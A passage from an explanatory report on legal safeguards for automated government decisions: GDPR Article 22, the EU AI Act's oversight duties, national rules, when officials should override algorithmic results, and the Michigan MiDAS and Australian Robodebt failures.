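The periodic check matters because criteria that look neutral can still select one group too often. Some criteria, such as the weights in a neural network (a type of learned model), cannot be examined properly. The authority thinks that public bodies may not use a selection rule with such criteria, because a citizen could not effectively challenge it in court. The last condition is that the body must tell the citizen, no later than when it announces the final decision, why it selected her. A more general explanation may be enough if the details would undermine supervision.

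The Dutch tax office runs every return through a set of selection rules. Many of these rest on general assumptions, such as that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes. Because the office uses the rules to evaluate everyone, the authority considers that it profiles all taxpayers, including those it does not select.

If the system does not select a return, it issues the assessment without an official. Article 40 can apply even though profiling came first, because the authority treats the choice not to select the return as separate from the assessment. The assessment follows the figures that the taxpayer, her bank or her employer supplied, and the profile does not change the amount, so the assessment is not "based on" profiling. This reasoning is a little technical, but it reflects what happens to the taxpayer, who gets the assessment she asked for.

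If the system does select a return, an official must at least check whether the assumption behind the selection holds in this case. For a first-time buyer, this could mean checking whether she deducted her mortgage costs correctly. The assessment then falls outside Article 22, provided the official knows how the selection rule works. That condition is hard to meet, since many officials probably see only that a file has arrived in their queue. The authority published more detailed guidance on meaningful intervention in 2025.

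The authority based its advice on a description of the process and did not investigate what officials did in practice. Its conclusion about tax returns therefore depends on the manual checks being genuine.

### The objection to the advice

The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the advice in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal, in April 2025. She argued that the five conditions are hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. She also argued that the authority had overlooked the right to respect for private life. The MP Van Nispen put her criticism to state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), a set of parliamentary questions and answers.

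They replied that the mismatch was understandable because the conditions are meant for risk selection that falls outside Article 22. This is only partly convincing. The requirement of human intervention before any consequences and the rule against other significant effects do help determine whether Article 22 applies. The conditions on discrimination and on informing the citizen come from equality law and the duty to give reasons. The advice would have been clearer if the authority had separated these two groups. But a condition can bind a public body without coming from Article 22, so Çapkurt's point does not make the conditions wrong.

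Her point about private life is more serious. Even if Article 22 does not apply, a public body that combines people's data to look for risks may interfere with their private lives, and European human rights law requires that interference to have a basis in legislation. The state secretaries agreed and added that such a law must be clear, foreseeable and accessible. They found the basis in the statutes that give each public body its tasks.

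Much depends on how specific such a statute has to be. If a law requires the tax office to check returns, citizens can probably foresee that someone will compare a return with the employer's figures. It is much less obvious that they could foresee a model that combines data about their homes, families and past behaviour. The government's answer seems adequate for simple selection rules, but it leaves the more intrusive ones open to challenge.

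Van Nispen and colleagues also discussed whether public bodies were already breaking the law. The state secretaries answered that, as far as they knew, risk selection had consequences only after meaningful human intervention. In the same document, they admitted that nobody had definitively settled what makes intervention meaningful, and they declined to publish a list of all the government's profiling algorithms. Their assurance is therefore weak evidence of what officials do.

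### The AI Act

While Article 22 concerns individual decisions, the EU's AI Act regulates the systems and the organisations involved with them. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, conclude that oversight has to be more than formal or symbolic.

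Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, including public bodies. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure the input data they control are relevant, and monitor how the system performs. If they find a serious risk, they must report it and stop using the system.

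A public body could breach Article 26 by assigning oversight to a temporary worker who isn't allowed to override the system, even if the system itself is easy to override. Neither article generally requires someone to review every result, so a team that monitors a benefits system and can stop it may satisfy both articles even if nobody reads most files. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For these systems, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

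Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, many of which are in public functions such as education, migration, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The list includes AI that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that an unlisted system does not become high-risk even if an authority uses it in a way that seriously affects people's rights.

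The AI Act would probably not help the tenant, even though her case concerns an essential benefit. According to its preamble, the Act should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and her application was refused after a simple comparison of two amounts. A learned model advising the same office on the same benefit would probably be high-risk, but a wrong refusal would matter about as much to the applicant in either case.

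### When the European rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national supervision were running late. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Articles 14 and 26 now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A municipality that introduces a model for welfare applications in 2027 could therefore use it for about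 three years before these duties apply.

The same amendments weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter competence requirement in Article 26 does not yet apply, so for now the AI Act gives little assurance that a reviewing official understands the system.

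Article 22 of the GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to list when fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Authorisation by law would remain one of the grounds. The European Parliament and Council did not include this change in the regulation they adopted in July 2026, which amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery.

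### National models

Countries also have their own rules on when a system may decide alone. EU members apply them alongside the GDPR.

| Jurisdiction | When a system may decide without an official | What people must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (federal procedure act) | When a legal provision permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | Consider relevant information from the citizen that the system cannot process |
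| Finland | When nothing needs case-by-case consideration, or a person has already dealt with that part | Write the processing rules in advance; the citizen must normally be able to request reconsideration free of charge |
| Canada (federal government) | When the expected impact is at level I or II of four | Take the final decision at levels III and IV |
| United Kingdom | In most cases, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health data | Intervene when the person affected asks for it |
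| Italy (AI in public administration) | AI may only support the decision | Take the decision and bear responsibility for it |

Germany and Finland both look at the kind of judgement that a case requires. In her comparison of national systems, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini considers Germany the strictest because of section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. She also explains that if someone submits comments or documents that the algorithm cannot evaluate, the authority must consider them separately. If a German tenant wrote "my employer halved my hours" on her application, a human should therefore consider that sentence. The safeguard would be much less useful if the form had no space for such comments.

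Finland's 2023 rules are more flexible because an official can first settle the part that needs judgement. But they require people to write the processing rules beforehand, which seems to rule out letting a machine-learning model make the decision itself.

In Canada, whether a human must take part depends on how serious the system's effects are likely to be. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied since 2019, a federal department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on its likely effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, among other things. The levels range from I, for brief and reversible effects, to IV, for permanent and irreversible ones. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points in the process, and a human must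 make the final decision.

The Canadian approach has an advantage for decisions that are legally simple but have severe consequences. Withdrawing someone's only income may require no more than applying a fixed rule, so German or Finnish law might allow a system to do it alone, whereas a Canadian department would have to consider how hard the effects are to reverse. But the Canadian approach assigns one level to the whole system. If a programme's mistakes are usually easy to repair, its system may be assigned level II, and an unusual applicant who could lose her home would then have no guarantee of a human decision.

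The UK has moved towards permitting automation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, as long as people can get information about them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data. The Act defines "solely automated" as having no meaningful human involvement, and organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful, so the test may change without a new act of parliament.

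British public bodies must also follow the common law, including the rule against fettering their discretion. According to Ferrari Zumbini, an authority need not check every decision it makes in bulk, but it needs some quality control, such as checking samples or offering a human appeal. Checking a sample of the housing office's refusals might well have revealed the problem with last year's tax records, though probably too late for the first people affected.

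Italy took the opposite approach in Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025. It limits AI in public administration to a supporting role and leaves a person solely responsible for the decision. Ferrari Zumbini reads this as a duty to review every output and a freedom to override it. The law extends to AI what Italian judges had already required through the principle of non-exclusivity. For an office that handles hundreds of thousands of applications, reviewing every output would take so many people that the office might be tempted to let staff sign outputs without reviewing them.

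### When should the official disagree?

Most of these rules concern whether a human can intervene, and hardly any specify when that person should reach a different result. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that an overseer be able to disregard an output, but it does not list the circumstances in which she should. The Canadian directive requires a human decision at level III but does not specify how much weight the human should give the system's recommendation. An official could meet every requirement about training and authority and still not know whether a doubtful payslip justifies departing from the result.

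A few rules go somewhat further. Ferrari Zumbini explains that Estonia encourages automation but requires human intervention when an algorithm cannot safeguard values such as privacy, security or the correctness of the decision. She also derives from Italian law a duty to verify that a result fits both the legal system and the specific case. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the most practical instruction: officials should check whether the assumption behind a risk selection is true for the person selected, and should not hold it against that person if it is false.

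Even that instruction works only if the decision is based on an assumption that the official can test. The decision in the tenant's case wasn't based on any assumption about her as a person, so an official who followed the instruction would still have missed the mistake.

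## When should an official deviate from the algorithm's result?

The public body owes the citizen the decision that the law requires. An algorithmic result is only an attempt to work out that decision and has no legal force of its own. An official should therefore deviate if she can point to something that makes the result wrong in this case, or too harsh for its purpose. If she only feels that something is wrong, she has good reason to investigate, but she cannot base a decision on that feeling.

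An official's options also depend on whether the power is bound or discretionary. In Dutch statutes, words such as "may" or "is authorised to" usually give the authority a choice of outcome, while "in the opinion of" lets it judge whether a condition is met. But the answer is often found in case law, which caseworkers can hardly search for every file. Pels Rijcken therefore advises public bodies to document for their staff how much discretion each power leaves.

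### Wrong or outdated data

Thieves stole a Dutch driver's car, but the government's systems did not record the theft. For years the owner had to pay road tax on the missing car and received fines because it had not passed its periodic inspection.

An official with a file like this has to find out where the car is. Dutch public bodies must often use data from official registers, but this duty has limits. According to Pels Rijcken, a body may initially assume that a register is correct, but must investigate if there are strong signs that it isn't, and the actual situation should prevail. The Land Registry Act, for example, allows a body to use a different figure if the registered one would keep it from doing its job properly.

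Under a bound power, the official corrects the wrong fact and applies the rule, whatever the outcome. Under a discretionary power, she must also weigh the interests again. For example, an inspector may have imposed a heavy fine because the register listed three earlier violations, two of which belonged to another firm. The official must then reconsider the fine as well as delete the two entries, because the inspector might have chosen a warning if the register had listed only one violation.

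Sometimes the citizen caused the mistake. A Dutch farmer applying for a subsidy accidentally ticked the box for cattle vaccinated once, although his had been vaccinated twice, and so lost his claim to it. A neighbour whose cattle had also been vaccinated twice, and who filled in the form correctly, would have received the subsidy, so correcting the farmer's form would treat the two farmers equally.

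The official may also need to warn other offices. Van Eck, Bovens and Zouridis report in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat* that a successful objection does not always undo all the harm from an automated decision, because other offices' systems cannot always handle a retroactive correction.

### A relevant fact the system cannot receive

A woman who looks after her father three nights a week applies for a resident's parking permit in his street. The online form only accepts a registered address, and hers is across town.

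The official should first check which facts the law makes relevant. If the law reserves these parking permits for registered residents, she has a bound power and must refuse despite the father's care, unless the law contains an exception. If the municipality may grant a permit to anyone who needs to park there regularly, she has discretion and must consider the father's care, which can be decisive even though the form has no box for it.

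In a reply to the Council of State's 2018 advice, published in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government summarised the concern that an automated process cannot take circumstances into account unless the algorithm provides for them. An official who reads only the fields on her screen has the same limitation, so she also needs to read the letters and attachments.

### A rule translated wrongly into code

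For some time, Dutch drivers with a bicycle rack on their car received undeserved speeding fines because the system misclassified the racks as trailers. Cars with trailers have a lower speed limit.

If an algorithm issues a fine because it treats a bicycle rack as a trailer, an official exercising a bound power should apply the statute instead. A programmer has no authority to extend the legal meaning of "trailer", even by accident. The official should be more careful when the meaning of the law is open to argument. If the office's lawyers have chosen one defensible reading, she should raise her doubts with them rather than deviate on her own, because otherwise the outcome will depend on which official handles the case.

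When an authority has discretion, something that looks like a coding mistake may be a policy choice. Suppose a city's system schedules yearly inspections only for restaurants with more than 50 seats. An inspector may think 40 would be a better threshold, but this does not entitle her to ignore the city's choice. To deviate, she would have to show that the code differs from the policy the city adopted, or that a restaurant needs an exception.

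### A case unlike those the model learned from

A welfare office trains a model on applications from employees with a steady monthly wage. The model then calculates a high probability that a theatre technician, who is paid per production, has made a mistake. His income is unusual compared with the training data but normal for his profession.

A score cannot prove that someone meets or fails a legal condition. Under a bound power, the official therefore decides on the technician's actual income, and the score can only give her a reason to check it. Under discretion, she may treat a score as one indication among others, for example when deciding which businesses to inspect first, but she should give it less weight the more the case differs from those in the training data. In its reply in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government made the related point that a statistical connection does not show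 that a citizen has done anything wrong.

A model can also be wrong about the people it was built for. The US state of Idaho used a statistical formula to set care budgets for disabled adults. Smuha (2024) recounts in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law* that recording an additional neurological impairment lowered a person's budget by $8,095, and a high need for help with eating lowered it by $5,715. Even an official who does not understand the statistics can see that people should not get less money for having greater needs.

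### Suspected discrimination

An official may notice that nearly all the files a model sent her this month concern people born abroad. The pattern could be due to chance or discrimination, so she should report it to someone who can compare the figures for the whole office.

In the meantime, the official should not hold the algorithm's selection against anyone. In its advice on a bill about sharing data between authorities, the Council of State (Raad van State) warned that a major risk of profiling is that a person may suffer for a group characteristic that does not apply to him. It repeated this warning in its 2021 report *Digitalisering wetgeving en bestuursrechtspraak*.

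Under a bound power, the official decides each case on the facts. She cannot award a benefit to someone who does not qualify to make up for an unfair selection. Where she has discretion, she can ignore the score and rely on other information. She can also decide against an intrusive step, such as a home visit, if the selection is the only reason for it. If she learns that the model uses nationality where it is legally irrelevant, she should stop using its results at once. A court may still have to decide whether the authority can use what it has already found.

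### A lawful result that does too much harm

A glazier needed traffic exemptions to park his three vans all over the city. He submitted three applications on the same day and had to pay €250 for each. He later discovered that one application could have covered all three vans, which the website had not made clear. The fee was correct for three applications, but charging him three times served little purpose. The local ombudsman treated the case as an obvious mistake, and the authority agreed to charge him only once.

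An official with discretion must take this kind of harm into account under Article 3:4 of the Dutch Awb. If she is exercising a bound power, she can do so only under an exception in the law. Whether there is one depends on where the strict rule comes from.

If the rule is only a policy rule, which an authority has made about its own powers, Article 4:84 of the Awb applies. The authority must follow its policy unless special circumstances would make the consequences for someone disproportionate to the policy's purpose, in which case it must depart from the policy. Dutch courts have since held that circumstances the authority foresaw when it wrote the policy can also require a departure. A draft bill would remove the words "special circumstances" for this reason, according to its explanatory memorandum, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Consultatieversie Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*.

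Article 4:84 does not apply to statutes and other binding regulations, but these may contain a hardship clause, which lets the authority depart from a rule when applying it would be too harsh in a particular case. The official has to read the clause closely, because it may cover only one article of the law or only certain kinds of hardship. Authorities often put hardship clauses in their policy rules too, but Pels Rijcken points out that these add nothing if they merely repeat Article 4:84.

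### When the statute allows no exception

If a binding rule made by a minister or a municipal council has no hardship clause, the principle of proportionality applies to it in full. However, on 1 March 2023, a special chamber of the Council of State, which included judges from the country's other highest courts, held that Article 3:4 does not allow a proportionality test when an act of parliament creates a bound power. The chamber reasoned that parliament has already weighed the interests.

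The chamber left a narrow exception for special circumstances that parliament did not fully take into account. These can include consequences that do not fit what parliament can have intended or foreseen. For example, parliament may well have accepted that careless people would miss a deadline without having thought about people who missed it because the authority gave them the wrong date. Treaties and EU law can also require a proportionality test. A caseworker should normally take such a case to a lawyer, since deviating would mean setting aside an act of parliament.

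The draft bill would extend the proportionality test to bound powers in acts of parliament. The government calls this a safety valve for cases in which applying a rule mechanically leads to a disproportionate outcome, and expects the ordinary rules to be enough in most cases. The bill is still some way from becoming law. Heerma (2026) told parliament in June, in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, that the government would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages so that public bodies can carry it out.

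A separate bill on enforcing social security law would write the case law on proportionality into statute, according to *Motie van de leden Ceder en Neijenhuis* (Ceder and Neijenhuis, 2026). But parliamentary answers published by 1848 show that the bill does not cover the Dutch allowances for rent, health care and childcare. It would therefore not help tenants who receive the rent allowance.

### Reasons to follow the result

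An official may have good reason to deviate from the algorithm's result but lack the authority to do so. Dutch officials decide under a mandate from their public body, and Pels Rijcken reports that many feel restricted by its terms or by what they believe those terms to be. An official should check whether her mandate covers the deviation and, if it does not, pass the file to a more senior colleague.

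Equal treatment is a weak objection to correcting mistakes, since the office can correct them for everyone affected. It is a stronger objection to relief for hardship, as with the father whose debt the caseworker reduced. Public bodies have few tested methods for deciding whether two cases are alike. Pels Rijcken suggests that officials regularly compare their decisions with one another.

This problem has also come up in Dutch politics, where a bill would give public bodies more discretion in enforcement. An amendment by the politician Heutink would require the government to examine every two years whether the wider discretion affects equal treatment (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

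People need to be able to predict what the authority will do. A restaurant owner who spends €40,000 on ventilation because the rules require it has good reason to complain if an official waives the requirement for the restaurant next door. This is another reason to reserve exceptions for cases that the ordinary rule handles poorly.

Finally, the official may be biased herself. She may find hardship more convincing in a well-written letter, or in the story of someone whose life resembles her own. Van Eck and colleagues list as a benefit of automation that citizens no longer depend on officials' prejudices and moods. Smuha adds that making officials justify a deviation can discourage corruption, although it may also discourage them from correcting a wrong result. Whether officials' deviations improve decisions overall has to be tested empirically, not inferred from their confidence in their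 own judgement.

### Deviating against the citizen

So far, most of these deviations have helped the citizen. Suppose another tenant applies to the housing office. His latest tax record shows an income of €20,000, below the €26,000 limit, so the system proposes to grant the benefit. But a caseworker sees recent payslips that add up to €30,000 a year.

The power is bound, so if his current income really is €30,000, she has to refuse. Overlooking the mistake might not help him, because the office could discover it later and reclaim money he has already spent. The legal ground for correcting a fact is the same whether the correction helps or harms the person concerned.

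But hardship exceptions only work in the citizen's favour, and no clause lets an official be harsher than the law because someone seems undeserving. The caseworker also needs firmer evidence to refuse than to pay. Two months of overtime may explain the payslips, and the man could lose his home if she wrongly refuses, whereas the office can usually correct a wrong payment later.

She should also hear him first. Article 4:7 of the Awb requires the office to hear an applicant before a refusal, and Article 4:8 sets a similar duty for decisions nobody applied for, such as withdrawing a benefit. If the office has already heard him about other matters, it should hear him again about the payslips, because he has not yet had a chance to explain them.

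The Awb's exception for financial decisions weakens this protection. Pels Rijcken finds the exception striking, since authorities automate these decisions most, and recommends that they offer a hearing anyway. The draft bill on Internetconsultatie.nl would abolish the exception for decisions that directly affect how much a person has to spend.

### Does code remove discretion?

All these grounds are useful only if an official can still act on them. Smuha argues that turning law into code threatens this. Officials can interpret a written rule in light of its purpose, whereas a programmed rule takes effect automatically. Belgian migration law, for example, lets people apply for a residence permit from within the country in "exceptional circumstances". Parliament left the term open so that officials could recognise circumstances nobody had foreseen. A programmer would have to decide beforehand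 which circumstances count and which data can show them.

In the US state of Indiana, an automated welfare process denied people benefits for refusing to cooperate, and it counted even a missed phone call from a caseworker as a refusal. Smuha thinks officials may hesitate to deviate even when a system only advises them, because they have targets to meet or know too little about the system to challenge it.

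In Van Eck and colleagues' account of the same change, discretion moves from caseworkers to the people who design the systems. These designers also choose which systems to connect and which gaps in the legislation to repair.

Designers can write rules that send exceptional cases to a person. In 2014, computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions. Officials handled the rest, either because risk rules called for an extra check or because a case had international aspects and the system lacked the necessary data. Van Eck and colleagues report that the Dutch tax office left about 10 per cent of its roughly 11 million yearly returns to officials.

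This is a good answer to the claim that code necessarily removes discretion, but it requires designers to anticipate which cases will be exceptional, and Smuha argues that nobody can foresee them all. Citizens therefore need a way to send their case to a person. Pels Rijcken suggests showing them each step of the automated process, with a button to report a mistake. The person who receives the case also needs the legal power to decide differently, or she can only repeat the refusal.

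An official's power to deviate has to come from the legislation. Lokin (2026), in *Digitaal disciplineren anno 2026*, argues that lawmakers should consider digital implementation when they develop a law, or even the policy behind it. A presentation for the Dutch parliament, published by the Staten-Generaal, similarly advises lawmakers to consider how open terms and hardship clauses affect the conversion into code. A program cannot determine what counts as hardship in every case, but it can stop and refer the case to an official when an applicant claims hardship.

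### The Dutch test for new bills

The Dutch senate's committee on digitalisation has drawn up a list of questions for assessing legislation. The *Lijst met vragen en aandachtspunten bij de beoordeling van wetgeving* asks whether public bodies have enough discretion to depart from the outcome of an automated process if the facts and circumstances call for it. It also asks whether a person can intervene at any time and correct mistakes in the data. The committee adopted the list on 20 May 2025, and its chair sent it to the other committees a week later (Veldhoen (2025), in *Brief van de voorzitter van de commissie Digitalisering*).

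The committee took the question about discretion from the division of the Council of State (Raad van State) that advises on bills. The Council explained in 2021 that the question matters for both fully and partly automated decisions, because the duty of care requires that an authority can revisit the automated process.

Another question on the list is whether a bill limits the number of open terms, so that the people who write the software have little room to interpret them. A bill can satisfy both this question and the previous one, despite their apparent conflict, if it combines a precise main rule with a separate power for officials to make exceptions.

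A bill that fails the checklist can still become law. The committee proposed to try the checklist for a year and evaluate it in spring 2026. The lower house has its own questions, published in Officiële bekendmakingen. One is whether anyone has already translated a bill into "if-then" rules and tested the resulting code. That question might have helped the tenant, because lawmakers would have seen "current income" turn into "income on the latest tax record".

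### The tenant's application

Suppose the housing office had sent the tenant's file to a caseworker before refusing her, because her recent wages differed so much from her tax record. Her payslips for March and April each show about €1,330, half of what she earned before.

The first three grounds all apply: the income figure is out of date, the system has no field for a recent loss of hours, and both problems arise because the code mistranslates "current income". No learned model was involved, and nothing in the file suggests discrimination. The caseworker does not need a hardship clause, because the statute itself entitles the tenant to the benefit.

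The caseworker still has to rule out a temporary drop in income, so she asks for the new employment contract, which confirms that the employer has permanently halved the tenant's hours. Equal treatment does not require her to refuse, because the statute should be applied to every applicant's current income. She has the authority to correct an income figure, so she enters €16,000 and grants the benefit. She does not need to hold a hearing, because the tenant gets what she asked for.

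If the statute had based the benefit on last year's income, Article 4:84 would not help, because it applies to policy rules, not statutes. A suitable hardship clause would allow the caseworker to consider that the tenant has lost half her wages and may lose her flat, and that the benefit exists to help people with low incomes pay their rent.

Without such a clause, Dutch law would probably require the caseworker to refuse the benefit. Parliament must have known that some people's incomes fall from one year to the next, so the exception in the 2023 ruling would probably not apply. The caseworker could still help the tenant look for other support and report the problem to the ministry.

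## What happened where officials did not or could not correct wrong results?

The tenant's application could still succeed because a caseworker checked her payslips and had the authority to change a figure. In the US state of Michigan, in the Netherlands and twice in Australia, public bodies ran large programmes in which nobody made such a check, or somebody did but the wrong result stood. Most of the technology was simple, and the worst mistakes came from rules that people had written.

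### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to run its unemployment benefits. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire and applied fixed rules called "logic trees". It then issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money, if necessary from tax refunds and wages.

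The logic trees in MiDAS classified any failure to reply within 10 days (14 by post) as fraud. They did the same when a claimant ticked certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no means of assessing it, according to the facts in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency demanded that one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380.

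Case files show some human involvement in MiDAS, which people often describe as a system without humans. Staff could carry out every step except generating the questionnaire. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened the files and the system closed them within seconds, late in the evening. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside almost every step. The agency had sent her questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived, and a later notice came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address by telephone, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and two weeks later the agency issued another fraud finding. She eventually won an appeal.

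Staff involvement helped so little partly because employees applied the same logic trees as the computer. If a file contained no reply, the official was supposed to find fraud. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to let MiDAS recommend decisions and have an examiner review them. Even under that plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a recommendation but not to accept one. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, though that hesitation may have been the agency's best safeguard.

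The state later reviewed all fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency first handled the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer resolved it | 40,195 | 85% |
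| The computer started it and referred it to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Some sources give a higher figure of 93 per cent, which comes from an earlier, partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers as 20,965 of 22,427 cases.

It is unclear whether investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not explain how it chose which cases to refer and may have referred those with stronger evidence of fraud. A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. In most reversed cases, people had received too much but had not intended to deceive anyone. Still, human involvement did not reliably prevent wrong findings of fraud, since reviewers overturned more than four in ten of the investigators'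 cases.

Halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of them, it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who earned $6,000 in January and lost her job in February would seem to have worked through March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. In another 15 per cent of reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, which the first official could perhaps have done too.

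The review covered 49,910 people, and the percentages imply about 44,000 reversed findings. The trade magazine Government Technology reported that MiDAS reopened cases from as far back as 2007, so some people had little chance of noticing the accusation in time.

The claimants won only part of what they wanted in court. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit assumed, as the claimants alleged, that no human took part in the fraud findings, and let one claim about fair procedure continue. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the same court had more evidence. The four remaining claimants had lost money only months or years after the agency issued its notices, and could have appealed in between. No earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, so the court granted two supervisors immunity. It did not decide whether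 the questionnaires and notices were good enough.

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Trained staff now decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The state also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The duty to contact people is probably more useful than the requirement that staff decide cases, since Davison's file already contained many staff names.

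After the 2017 review, the state set out to refund more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), but it reached far fewer people than MiDAS had accused. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*, the Michigan Supreme Court had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015. That left 8,205 people, of whom only 3,206 filed claims. The state is still replacing the computer system. The new system's tax functions went live in February 2026, and the agency expected the benefits part that summer, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *MiUI Overview* (2026).

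### Robodebt

Australia made a similar averaging mistake on a national scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government used its Robodebt scheme to look for overpaid social security benefits. The department responsible took people's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the period it covered to get an assumed income for each fortnight. It then compared this with the income they had reported while on benefits.

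Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half, correctly reporting that she has no income. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. With an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been entitled to only A$125. The system would therefore calculate an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, or A$5,525 in total, although the department had paid her the right amount.

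Averaging works for someone with the same wage all year. But many people claim benefits because their income has just changed, so the method was least reliable for the group it targeted.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between two records gave officials a reason to investigate. Austaxpolicy, a blog on tax policy, explains that the scheme reduced this investigation and often calculated the debt directly from averaged income. BTW Media, a news site, distinguishes a manual version from 2015, an online one from 2016 and later versions with more staff involvement. The faulty calculation remained for four years despite these changes, and the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income.

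Wrong results also passed because the department made citizens disprove them. A person received a letter about the discrepancy and had to explain it, for which she might need payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had more power to get these documents because, as Community Legal Centres Australia points out, it could have compelled employers or banks to produce them. Many people could not get them, and the department treated a failure to explain the discrepancy as confirmation of the debt, much as MiDAS treated a missing questionnaire as fraud.

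In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach said the government had asserted at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* mistakenly gives the larger amount as the sum recovered.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to an overview by APRA (2024), Australia's banking and insurance regulator. Those rules were based on what a person earned in each fortnight. In a preface published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging income without other evidence "patently unreliable".

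The commissioner was also investigating why the scheme lasted so long. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual social security decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, and the government had legal advice that the method was unlawful. A person who reached the tribunal could get her debt overturned, but the department went on averaging everyone else's income.

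From 2020 onwards, the government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, including that officials had tried to mislead investigations. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach approved another A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers some relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after a death connected to a Robodebt. About 125,000 people had registered, and the total cost to the government had passed A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). People can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, with payments from mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

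In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government promised to put humans "back at the centre of human services". The promise addresses the missing investigations and the burden on citizens, but it would not by itself have corrected the averaging. An official who spread A$26,000 over 26 fortnights by hand would have calculated the same false debt.

### Revenue NSW and the emptied bank accounts

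Revenue NSW collects unpaid fines in the Australian state of New South Wales. It has discretion to issue a garnishee order, which obliges a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account. From 2016 a computer system selected debtors and sent the orders to banks electronically, and no official considered whether to use the power against a particular person.

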